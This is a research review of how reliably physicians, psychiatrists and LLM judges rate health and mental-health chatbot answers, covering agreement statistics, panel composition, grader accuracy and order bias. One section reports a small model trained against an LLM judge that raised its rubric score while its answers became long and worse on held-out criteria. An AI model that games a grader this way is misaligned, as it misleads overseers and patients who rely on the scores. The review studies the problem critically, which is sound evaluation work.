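The harm scores also complicate the account of Rater C's outlook. In the rubric, a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm, and a 5 for likelihood means no harmful content. But when Jafari and colleagues discuss the results, they take high scores on these two factors to mean more harm. On that reading, Rater C found the replies both more dangerous and less helpful than the other psychiatrists did, which the researchers describe as a unified framework. By the rubric's definitions, Rater C found the replies safer than the other two raters did, while giving the lowest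 marks on five of the other six factors.

The rubric's definitions are more likely the right ones, because the psychiatrists had them on screen as they rated. Under the opposite reading, Rater C would also have seen severe and nearly certain harm in most of the replies. A rater could coherently find a reply harmless but cold and lacking in disclaimers, but Jafari and colleagues describe a different outlook.

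The interviews are good evidence of what the psychiatrists valued but weaker evidence of why they gave their scores, since people can find principled reasons for a score after giving it. Only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, and nobody rated the same reply twice, so the study can't separate the effect of an outlook from personal habits or inconsistency. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and acknowledge that further calibration might help.

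### Can clearer questions improve agreement?

In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of rating format directly. Six physicians rated answers to 100 questions from real patients. Each question had three answers, one each from GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and a physician, and three physicians rated each answer. They rated some answers as a whole and others one sentence at a time.

| Quality | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement on sentences |
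| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Mentions risks | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

The ranges reflect two ways of processing the sentence ratings. Rating individual sentences improved agreement on correctness, which physicians can check one statement at a time, but reduced agreement on relevance, probably because relevance depends on the whole answer. To judge risks, physicians have to notice what is missing, and neither format made that easy.

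The improvement in agreement on correctness may be partly an artefact, because physicians considered nearly all the sentences correct and Randolph's kappa, the measure of agreement, doesn't adjust for how common each label is. The format also changed which answers scored highest for correctness. When physicians rated whole answers, the physician-written ones scored 0.78, against 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama. When they rated individual sentences, the scores were 0.99, 0.98 and 0.93 respectively. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers gave the models credit for longer explanations.

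Specific questions also produced more reproducible rankings than some general ones in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), which compared two AI systems and primary care physicians in simulated consultations. Two patient actors each completed the same ten scenarios. Rankings from checklists written for each case were moderately to highly reproducible, with Kendall's tau between 0.55 and 0.92, while rankings on some general scales, such as explaining information clearly, were poorly reproducible. Each ranking had only three entries, and the consultations differed between actors, so this is only suggestive evidence about the rubrics.

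Experts can agree on some emotional qualities. In Chi and colleagues' study, the two experts often disagreed about endorsement, but they reached a kappa of 0.80 on how much a reply soothed the user.

Training may help too. In early work on VERA-MH, a benchmark of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, pairs of clinicians gave the same rating only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the question. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) attributes this partly to limited training with the rubric. Clinicians in a later validation study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. The developers had also simplified the rubric, so training alone doesn't explain the higher agreement, but experts can evidently agree about conversations on suicide. Training doesn't always lead to agreement that high. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable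 Skills* (2026), two experts who rated conversations about conflict resolution and project management had kappas of 0.45 to 0.64 after several rounds of calibration.

### High percentages can hide disagreement

Some studies of mental health chatbots report near-perfect agreement. In *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (Rahman, Badawi and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians rated 267 replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. After the researchers grouped the scores into inadequate (1 or 2) and adequate (3 to 5), all three clinicians agreed 96% of the time. The average score was 4.69, so very few ratings can have been inadequate. If each clinician had rated a random 1.3% of replies inadequate, all three would still have agreed on about 96%.

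Rahman and colleagues also report that at least two of the three clinicians agreed in 100% of cases, but this is guaranteed when three raters choose between two categories.

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. Its six clinicians gave identical answers in 89.1% of comparisons on autonomy and boundaries. But if 94% of the answers were favourable, clinicians answering at random in those proportions would agree about 89% of the time, so the figure may not show a real contrast with Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists. The clinicians agreed less often, 65.7% of the time, on how severe a user's suicide risk was. That question has several ordered answers, which makes exact matches harder, and it concerns the user's condition rather than the quality of the chatbot's reply.

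### Where HealthBench's physicians disagree

HealthBench includes physicians' verdicts on whether replies met specific criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 physicians. The verdicts covered 34 criteria and 29,511 cases, where a case is one reply judged on one criterion. 94% of the cases were judged by exactly two physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

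| Source of variation in the verdicts | Share of variance |
| --- | --- |
| Physicians (some say "met" more often than others) | 2.4% |
| Criteria (replies meet some more often than others) | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the 81.8% to cases and treat it as noise in physicians' judgements. But their statistical model has no separate term for cases, so the figure also includes real differences between replies, such as when both physicians agree that one reply recommends emergency care and another doesn't.

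The disagreement rate gives a rough estimate of where the variance in verdicts comes from. Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so two random verdicts from the whole dataset would differ 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of the time. Two verdicts on the same case differed about 22% of the time. Disagreement therefore accounts for about 22/35, or 62%, of the variance, and the other 38% is common to physicians' verdicts. Criteria account for 16% of the total variance, which leaves about 22% for real differences between replies. Physicians' general leniency accounts for only 2.4%, so about 60% comes from disagreement over particular cases and physicians' own inconsistency.

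Differences in leniency had a much smaller effect in HealthBench than in the psychiatrists' ratings of boundaries. HealthBench's yes-or-no criteria may leave less room for raters to differ in strictness than a five-point scale does, although the studies differ in many other ways. If so, concrete criteria can remove most of the disagreement caused by strictness and still leave a lot of disagreement about individual replies.

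Borgohain and Mariathas also compared conversations that other physicians had labelled by type of uncertainty. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. Conversations with missing information may be graded on harder criteria, such as whether the reply asked the right questions, so missing information may not be the only cause of the higher rate. It also explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

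The psychiatrists had a similar difficulty when imagining who would receive a reply. Rater B said, "I might imagine a different person than you do". Jafari and colleagues think no rubric could fix this. A benchmark could reduce the problem by giving raters the user's age, history and access to care.

No physician judged the same case twice, so it is unknown how much of the remaining disagreement comes from individual physicians being inconsistent. The share could be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypical cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

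### What averaging repairs

Averaging several experts' ratings reduces the effect of one person's mistakes and preferences. Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, studied answers to questions about 12 invented patients with real data from continuous glucose monitors. Six senior diabetes clinicians wrote 144 answers, and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 answered the same questions. Three of the clinicians then rated each answer on six qualities. They were not told who had written it, and they never rated their own answers.

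For overall quality, the ICC was 0.272 for a single clinician and 0.529 for the average of three. The increase follows from a standard formula for the reliability of an average of k raters:

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

With three raters, the reliability of the average score is 3 × 0.272 / (1 + 2 × 0.272) = 0.53. The higher figure means that average scores from two groups of three clinicians, drawn from the same population, would resemble each other more closely than two individual clinicians' scores do. Averaging doesn't improve agreement between the individual clinicians. By the same formula, reaching 0.75 would take about eight clinicians for overall quality and about 32 for clinical accuracy, which had an ICC of only 0.087.

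In the diabetes study, agreement was lowest on accuracy, while empathy tied for the highest at 0.324. The chatbot's average lead over the clinicians was 1.06 points on empathy and 0.56 on accuracy, so the raters had a clearer difference to agree on in empathy. In *MATRI* (2026), a study of a maternal health assistant, three professionals instead agreed more on correctness (weighted kappa of 0.45) than on communication (0.14).

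The chatbot's lead also explains much of the overall ICC. The single-rater ICC was 0.154 within the chatbot's answers and 0.045 within the clinicians' answers. The panel rated the chatbot's answers higher on average, at 4.37 against 3.58, but agreed very little about which of the clinicians' answers were best. When raters made a definite guess about the author, they were right 87.5% of the time, so shared attitudes to the chatbot's style may have contributed to their agreement. Averaging the ratings would not remove any such effect.

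### What averaging hides

On the psychiatrists' boundaries scale, a 4 from Rater A and a 2 from Rater C average to 3. The rubric describes a 3 as a reply with a partial disclaimer that is still mildly over-directive, a description both raters might reject. Jafari and colleagues rightly object to treating such an average as the correct answer. It can still be a useful estimate of how a group of psychiatrists would score a reply overall, if the group is broad enough and readers know that the number is only that estimate.

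With two or three experts, the makeup of the group matters a great deal. The same 360 replies average 3.68 on boundaries if Raters A and B score them, and 2.84 if Raters B and C do. A benchmark with a pass mark of 3 would pass the replies with the first pair and fail them with the second. If psychiatrists in general vary as much as these three, the average of a three-person panel would typically be about 0.5 points away from the average of all psychiatrists, however many replies the panel rated. (Three people are too few to estimate that variation precisely.)

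Even when the same experts rate every chatbot, the choice of experts can affect the ranking. On boundaries, the psychiatrists disagreed most about GPT-5, where scores deviated by an average of 0.92 points, compared with 0.76 for Grok-4. Since Rater C gave almost everything a 2, the other two probably scored GPT-5's replies higher than the other models'. A panel of people like Rater A might therefore see a clear winner on boundaries, while people like Rater C would see almost no difference.

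Rules for settling disagreements can have a similarly large effect. In HealthBench, most disputed cases are one-to-one ties. If every case were treated as having two physicians, about 66% would count as "met" if both physicians had to say so, and about 88% if one were enough. In K-Bench, Vowels and colleagues took the most common answer and had two members of the research team review ties and discrepancies, so the reference also reflects those two people's judgement.

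Researchers who keep each expert's ratings can check whether the way they resolved disagreements affects their conclusions. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), a study of safety rules for mental health chatbots, two clinicians agreed in advance to use the more experienced one's label as the reference when they differed. The researchers kept the other clinician's labels and recalculated every conclusion that depended on the reference.

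Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical outlook before they start, so that a benchmark can report scores separately for each outlook. Their study had only one person per outlook, so it can't show whether this would work. To show that, a study would need several experts per outlook, and experts who share an outlook would have to agree with each other more than with the rest. Jafari and colleagues also recommend reporting agreement separately for each question. This requires no extra ratings, and neither does recalculating a chatbot ranking with each expert left out in turn.

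## What agreement between LLM judges and people shows

Researchers often justify an LLM judge by showing that it agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another. In an early example from 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench with those of 58 human labellers.

### GPT-4 and the MT-Bench labellers

The labellers compared answers from six chatbots, ranging from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which was not trained to follow instructions. Most labellers were graduate students. Zheng and colleagues call them experts, but the only reason they give is that the labellers are more skilled than average crowdworkers. The labellers are more like the student raters in earlier studies than like physicians or chatbot developers.

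GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. Zheng and colleagues define agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen raters give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question.

| Votes counted | GPT-4 and a labeller | Two labellers | Random guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First turn, without ties | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| First turn, with ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |
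| Second turn, without ties | 85% | 82% | 50% |
| Second turn, with ties | 66% | 67% | 33% |

The 85% agreement for the first turn excludes the 36% of comparisons in which the verdict from GPT-4, the labeller or both was a tie. The two figures for that turn imply that GPT-4 and the labellers agreed on only about a third of those comparisons. Some of this disagreement comes from different rules for ties. Labellers were told to use the tie button sparingly, while GPT-4's verdict was automatically counted as a tie whenever it changed with the order of the answers.

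Leaving out ties also hides differences between judges. On the first turn, Claude-v1 and GPT-4 both agreed with the labellers 85% of the time when ties were excluded. With ties included, agreement fell to 54% for Claude-v1 and 66% for GPT-4.

A judge can agree with labellers more than they agree with each other without being exceptionally good. If three labellers vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Zheng and colleagues therefore calculated an upper limit for a judge's agreement, which is how often the majority verdict matched an individual labeller's. On the first turn, this limit was 90% without ties and 81% with them. GPT-4 was 5 points below the limit without ties and 15 points below it with them.

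The labelling procedure may have raised agreement too. Labellers could skip up to five questions if they weren't confident, which probably removed some difficult comparisons. When a labeller disagreed with GPT-4, the website showed GPT-4's reasoning and asked whether it was reasonable. Labellers said yes in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's judgments may help people judge better. But they didn't test whether an equally fluent argument for the wrong answer would have persuaded labellers just as often, and GPT-4's arguments could be wrong. In one example from the paper, GPT-4 correctly calculated that a customer had spent $100, $90 and $90 on books, then endorsed a chatbot's total of $295 instead of $280.

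The paper doesn't say whether changed votes replaced the original ones in the data. If they did, and 34% of disagreements became agreements, an original agreement rate of 77% would have risen to 85%. The labellers' agreement with one another would probably have risen too, because they would all have been moving towards GPT-4's verdicts.

### Close chatbots and biased judges

Agreement between GPT-4 and the labellers rose from about 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs.

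Some of this increase requires no skill at judging individual answers. Suppose two raters each choose the stronger chatbot's answer 95% of the time, and their exceptions are unrelated. They will agree in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of comparisons. If the chatbots are closer in strength and each rater chooses the stronger one 60% of the time, they will agree in only 52%.

The chatbots in MT-Bench varied widely in quality. On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 gave LLaMA-13B an average score of 2.6 and itself 9.0. A benchmark that compares leading models has many more close pairs, so the 85% agreement from 2023 may be too high an estimate for it. LLM judges have also improved since then, so researchers need to measure agreement again with the judge and chatbots they use.

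An LLM judge can also agree with people in most comparisons and still be heavily biased towards one chatbot. For example, comparing six chatbots 100 times per pair would give 1,500 comparisons, 500 of them involving chatbot D. Human raters might prefer D in 250 of those 500. If an LLM judge gave the same verdicts but turned 75 of D's losses into wins, it would agree with the humans in 95% of all comparisons but raise D's win rate from 50% to 65%. A judge that made 75 mistakes in random directions would have the same agreement but barely change the ranking. At 85% agreement, the judge would disagree with the humans in 225 comparisons, which would raise D's win rate to 95% if every disagreement favoured D.

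Comparing each chatbot's win rate under the judge with its win rate under human raters would reveal this bias. Zheng and colleagues made this comparison and found similar win rates overall, although some judges gave certain chatbots more wins than people did.

Using several LLM judges does not replace this check. In a sample of Chatbot Arena votes without ties, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude each agreed with voters 83% to 87% of the time, but with one another 94% to 96%. If GPT-4 and Claude had disagreed with the voters independently of each other, they would have agreed with each other only about 75% of the time. The judges may have shared a bias, or the voters may have made odd choices that any careful judge would reject. In either case, a second LLM judge that agrees with the first adds much less evidence than an independent rater would.

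### VERA-MH's judge before and after revision

Spring Health, the mental healthcare company that developed the VERA-MH benchmark, has twice compared the benchmark's LLM judge with clinicians. Another LLM plays a user who may be at risk of suicide, and the chatbot under test responds. The judge then rates the whole conversation on five dimensions, including whether the chatbot asked clearly about suicidal thoughts and whether it guided the user to human help.

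The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* describes a 2025 pilot in which 15 clinicians rated an early set of conversations. The LLM judge was far more lenient than the clinicians. It gave the top rating, "best practice", 88% of the time, compared with 46% for the clinicians. The clinicians rated the chatbot's behaviour "actively damaging" 7% of the time, and the judge never did.

However, this judge would have passed the usual test, which is whether a judge agrees with people as often as they agree with one another. It matched individual clinicians' ratings 41% to 60% of the time, depending on the dimension, while the clinicians matched one another's 36% to 48% of the time. This is a very weak test when people agree poorly. A judge that always answered "best practice" would have matched 46% of the clinicians' ratings.

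The developers then revised the rubric and ran a larger study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues). Its authors all work for Spring Health and hold equity in the company, which also employs the six clinicians who supplied the ratings. The conversations, ratings and code are public, so outsiders can check the analysis.

The study used 90 simulated conversations, 30 each with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians rated every conversation using a form with 30 items. On each dimension, the most serious problem they found determined the rating: "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm" or "high potential for harm". A fourth option, "not relevant", was mainly for conversations with no sign of suicide risk. The LLM judges received the same items and instructions.

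Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 between clinicians and 0.81 between the GPT-4o judge and the clinicians' consensus, which was normally the rating that at least two of the three had given. The other judges' alphas with the consensus ranged from 0.77 to 0.82. A majority rating is steadier than one person's, so the 0.81 doesn't mean that GPT-4o was more reliable than a clinician. When compared directly with individual clinicians, GPT-4o gave a different rating in 232 of 1,350 cases, while the clinicians differed from one another in 229 of 1,350.

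The judge, GPT-4o, was no longer more lenient than the clinicians overall. It gave "best practice" 28% of the time, compared with 31% for the clinicians, and was harsher than their consensus exactly as often as it was more lenient. It tended to be harsher about guiding users to human help and more lenient about confirming risk, but these differences are based on a handful of conversations and may be due to chance.

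For a safety benchmark, missed dangers matter more than overall agreement. The clinicians' consensus included a little over 100 ratings of "high potential for harm". The four judges caught between 77% and 85% of these, so each missed roughly 16 to 24. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha (0.82) but caught the fewest, while GPT-5.2 caught the most with an alpha of 0.78. The differences are small, but they illustrate why alpha alone is a poor way to choose a safety judge. Researchers can correct an average score for a known rate of missed cases, but that doesn't show which dangerous conversations the judge missed.

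In the study by Bentley and colleagues, the LLM judge, GPT-4o, gave a milder rating in 61 cases where a clinician chose "high potential for harm", and it chose "high potential for harm" in 53 cases where a clinician gave a milder rating. These counts don't support the paper's description of the judge's disagreements as mostly conservative, which is based on the most common disagreement, where GPT-4o chose "high potential for harm" and a clinician chose "best practice".

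GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians' consensus also varied between chatbots. Its alpha was 0.92 on its own conversations and 0.71 on Gemini 3's, a larger gap than chance would easily produce. Alpha measures how closely the judge followed the clinicians, not whether its errors helped the chatbot, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-4o favoured itself. The other judges showed similar differences between chatbots. The clinicians also agreed with each other most about GPT-4o, and in practice rounds they had been less consistent on chatbots with longer, more complex replies. New chatbots may therefore be harder to judge than those in the study.

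Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, applied the current version of the benchmark to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. Only one of these models was in the validation study. They also increased the simulated users from 10 to 100. They cite the earlier agreement as a reason to trust the judge, but Bentley and colleagues say that updated versions need new validation.

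Results elsewhere in mental health are less encouraging. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) compared four LLM judges with human experts, using both versions of the ICC. For empathy and helpfulness, consistency ranged from 0.73 to 0.91 and absolute agreement from 0.29 to 0.74. The judges ranked replies much as the experts did but often used the scale differently. For safety and relevance, consistency ranged from 0.26 to 0.73 and absolute agreement from 0.12 to 0.28. A judge like this might be useful for ranking chatbots by empathy but a poor choice for deciding which replies pass a safety threshold.

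### Why VERA-MH's clinicians agreed

VERA-MH's clinicians agreed far more than the three psychiatrists whom Jafari and colleagues studied, but the two studies differed in many ways.

| | Psychiatrists' study | VERA-MH validation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Material | 360 single replies | 90 conversations of up to 20 turns |
| Questions | Eight factors, each on a five-point scale | 30 specific items, which determine ratings on five dimensions |
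| Raters | Three psychiatrists with varied specialties and orientations | Six clinicians from one company |
| Preparation | One 90-minute calibration session | Training and calibration, with feedback after each set of 30 conversations |
| Overall alpha | 0.15 | 0.77 |

Part of the gap could come from alpha itself, which can be very low when the items barely differ. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored chatbots day by day. On one measure, alpha was negative for four chatbots whose ratings hardly varied, even though the raters agreed more about those chatbots than about any others. VERA-MH's ratings were spread across all four options, which makes a high alpha easier to reach.

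But raw agreement also differed greatly. Two VERA-MH clinicians gave the same rating 83% of the time. Psychiatrists A and C, the most lenient and the strictest of the three overall, gave the same score only 33% of the time. The psychiatrists had five options instead of four, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Seeing whole conversations is also not enough to produce agreement, since the clinicians in the VERA-MH pilot saw them and still agreed poorly. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), 15 experts rated transcripts of simulated counselling, and the ICC for a single expert was between 0.03 and 0.26.

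Clinicians' alpha in the VERA-MH study was already 0.81 for the first 30 conversations, before they had received any feedback, so the feedback didn't create their agreement. Alpha was 0.77 over all 90 conversations, although it might have fallen further without the feedback. The rule that automatically marked the remaining dimensions "not relevant" when a conversation contained no risk had little effect on alpha, which stayed at 0.76 or higher in a check that removed those ratings.

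The form, the initial training and the choice of raters are all still plausible explanations for the improvement. Belli and colleagues credit the form, which splits the rubric into narrow questions, and cite the validation study as evidence. But no group in that study rated the same conversations without the form. The raters, conversations, rubric and training had also changed since the pilot, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one change.

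The raters' shared employer is another untested explanation for their agreement. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that common procedures and attitudes to risk at Spring Health could have raised agreement. Jafari and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately recruited psychiatrists with different backgrounds. If clinicians from other organizations used the VERA-MH form and agreed equally well, a shared workplace would be an unlikely explanation. If both groups rated the same conversations with both forms, researchers could also separate the effect of the raters from the effect of the questions.

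The form may also produce agreement by settling some clinical questions in advance. In VERA-MH, a chatbot's failure to ever remind the user that it is an AI counts as a problem with low potential for harm, while diagnosing the user counts as one with high potential for harm. VERA-MH's clinicians only had to decide whether the chatbot had done these things, whereas each psychiatrist using the boundaries scale also had to judge how serious they were. The clinicians' agreement suggests that experts can apply specific rules consistently, but not that they would all have chosen those rules.

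When the worst problem determines the rating, a small dispute can also produce very different ratings. If two clinicians disagree about a single serious item, one may give "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". That pair of ratings was the most common disagreement between clinicians, at 27.5% of the total.

### HealthBench's grader

HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 to decide whether a reply meets each criterion in its rubric. Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025), who introduced the benchmark, compared these decisions with physicians' verdicts. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) report that this comparison gave a macro-F1 of 0.709, and they also reran it.

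Macro-F1 gives equal weight to the labels "met" and "not met", however common each one is. For each label,

F1 = 2 × both / (2 × both + one),

where "both" is the number of cases in which the grader and the physician chose the label, and "one" is the number in which only one of them did. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. As *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains, this makes it less sensitive than raw agreement to an uneven mix of labels.

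The difference is large in HealthBench because physicians choose "met" 77% of the time. A grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time, but its F1 would be 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", an average of about 0.44. Random answers in the same proportions as the physicians' would average about 0.50.

On a random sample of 3,000 replies, Agnoli and colleagues found a macro-F1 of 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and physicians, and 0.681 between one physician and another. If GPT-4.1 answers "met" as often as physicians do, these scores correspond to disagreement in about 21% and 23% of cases, so its advantage over a second physician is small in practice.

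A grader could also agree with physicians more often than physicians agree with each other. Suppose each physician independently departs from the typical physician's verdict in 13% of cases. Two physicians would then disagree in about 23% of cases, but a grader that always gave the typical verdict would disagree with an individual physician in only 13%. Under these assumptions, GPT-4.1's disagreement rate of 21% could be considerably lower.

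The check also covers only a small part of the grader's work. It uses 34 consensus criteria, which apply to many conversations, whereas most of HealthBench's criteria apply to only one. In the part of HealthBench that Agnoli and colleagues used, 85% of the criteria were specific to one conversation. When they applied these rubrics to the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, GPT-4.1 graded the summaries as meeting 91% of the consensus criteria but only 43% of the specific ones. Because the two kinds of criteria differ so much, the grader's accuracy on the consensus criteria may not carry over to the specific ones.

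The grader may also overlook errors when a question is broad. GPT-4.1 graded 93% of the summaries it checked for errors as containing no factually incorrect information. But when the same grader checked for specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claims that physicians had listed in advance, it found at least one in 28% of the summaries that passed. Not all harmful advice is factually incorrect, so the two results don't always conflict, but the general check probably missed errors in some of these summaries.

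### Agreement after training

A judge that agrees with people about ordinary replies may do worse on replies from a chatbot trained to earn high scores. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this kind of training on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. An LLM judge scored the model's medical answers against rubrics, and the model received a reward based on its score.

After training, the model's score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which were not part of the training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers also became about four times as long. In response to "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria, one of which required that the referral to medical care not be buried in the text.

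An LLM, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, produced these scores, so physicians still need to confirm the decline. But when DeepSeek and GPT-5.6-luna compared medical answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers in 66% and 94% of pairs, respectively.

Training also widened the gap between judges. Before training, on about a quarter of the consensus criteria, a judge from the same family as the reward judge passed answers that DeepSeek failed. After training, it did so on nearly half. On science questions, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90%. A developer who had checked the judges only on the original model's answers would not have known how far they would diverge.

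Judge errors were not the paper's main explanation for the decline in medicine. Under the usual scoring, a model can make up for missing a critical instruction by adding easy advice that earns points elsewhere. The researchers recovered about a third of the loss by grouping the same criteria and giving credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group. A benchmark that combines verdicts badly can therefore produce a misleading total even when its judge agrees with physicians on every criterion.

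## Experiments on answer order, length and other surface features

Comparing a judge's verdicts with people's can reveal errors, but it rarely shows what caused them. A perturbation experiment tests one possible cause. Researchers change a feature that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of two answers, keep everything else the same, and see whether the verdict changes. This doesn't require human ratings, because if a judge prefers answer A when A comes first and answer B when B comes first, at least one verdict must be wrong.

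Researchers can test many features this way. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) adds labels to otherwise unchanged answers. The labels state details such as the answer's source or date, or its author's education, age, gender or ethnicity. Such an experiment reveals a bias only if the feature is irrelevant to the answer's quality. Answer order is clearly irrelevant, but an answer's date is more debatable because newer information may be more reliable. Length is the most disputed feature.

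### Answer order in 2023

Zheng and colleagues generated two similar answers to each of MT-Bench's 80 first-turn questions by running GPT-3.5 twice. Three LLM judges compared each pair in both orders. The researchers also tried adding three worked examples to the prompt, one showing a win for each side and one showing a tie.

| Judge | Worked examples | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
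| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude-v1 | No | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude-v1 | Yes | 63.7% | 21.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 55.0% | 16.2% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4 | No | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 77.5% | 10.0% | 12.5% |

(Where a row adds up to less than 100%, the judge gave the remaining verdicts in the wrong format.)

Comparing two answers from the same model is a hard test, since even people may struggle to tell them apart. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, 98.8% of its verdicts stayed the same after the answers were swapped. The figure was 67.5% for GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, which were closer in quality. Verdicts stayed the same for 86% of pairs in maths and coding, but only 42% in writing and 36% in the humanities. Order therefore has most influence when answers are close in quality or the question is open-ended,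 which is often the case when a dialogue benchmark compares leading chatbots.

The judges showed this bias even though the standard prompt told them to avoid it. Removing that instruction, along with the request for a short explanation, lowered GPT-4's consistency only from 65.0% to 62.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 80 questions. More detailed instructions don't reliably fix the problem either. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* tested open-weight judges, whose parameters anyone can download, on German clinical text. These judges had substantial order bias, and adding detailed rules for each criterion made most of them agree less with experts.

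Zheng and colleagues concluded that some of Claude-v1's apparent order bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A". Their prompt called the two chatbots "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". When they changed the names, Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 11.2% of cases, down from 75.0%, and the second in 28.7%. GPT-4's results barely changed.

The names of real models may have little effect on how LLM judges rank answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models rank eight answers to doctors' questions, with and without the names of the models that wrote them. Revealing the names changed the rank that judges gave their own answers, relative to the rank other judges gave those answers, by less than 0.1 places on average.

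### What the remedies leave unsolved

On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues dealt with order bias by judging every pair of answers in both orders and counting conflicting verdicts as ties. Judging each pair once in a random order takes half as many judgments, and each chatbot benefits from the bias about equally often.

Suppose a judge picks the first answer regardless of content in 30% of comparisons, and in the other 70% it prefers chatbot X to chatbot Y 60% of the time. With random order, X wins 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 57% of comparisons. The ranking is right on average, but the gap between the chatbots shrinks and many individual verdicts are still arbitrary. If the judge sees each pair in both orders and contradictory verdicts count as ties, X wins 42% of comparisons, Y wins 28% and 30% are ties. X's share of the decided comparisons is then the correct 60%, but this method takes twice as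 many judgments. It also doesn't distinguish genuine ties from cases in which the judge followed the order, so a judge that always chose the first answer would produce only ties.

Worked examples made all three judges more consistent, but GPT-3.5 switched from favouring the first answer to favouring the second. GPT-4's verdicts did not move noticeably closer to those of the human labellers. The longer prompts also cost four times as much, so Zheng and colleagues left the examples out of their main experiments.

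A more ambitious approach is to train the judge itself. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained small models on pairs of judgments about the same material after changing features such as order, length or formatting. On one test set, their best model agreed with human labels 76.8% of the time, compared with 75.7% without this stage of training. The stage might still have reduced bias considerably, because agreement with human labels is a poor measure of bias. But developers have to identify an irrelevant feature before they can train a judge to ignore it, and those who use a commercial model as the judge for their benchmark usually can't retrain it.

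### Answer order and newer judges

Norman and colleagues measured order bias on MT-Bench as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the first answer. Scores for the 21 judges ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, meaning one position won about 69% of Qwen's comparisons. Norman and colleagues describe frontier models as less biased than small, cheap ones, but there are clear exceptions, such as GPT-5.4, which scored 0.083 while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.013.

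Order can affect a judge's verdicts even when its score on this measure is low. If the judge favours the first answer on half of the questions and the second on the other half, the two biases cancel out. The share of verdicts that change after a swap avoids this problem. Its median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% on MT-Bench to 38.0% on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent on JudgeBench. Both medians are well below GPT-4's 35% in 2023, but that test used nearly equal answers, so the actual improvement is probably smaller than the difference in rates.

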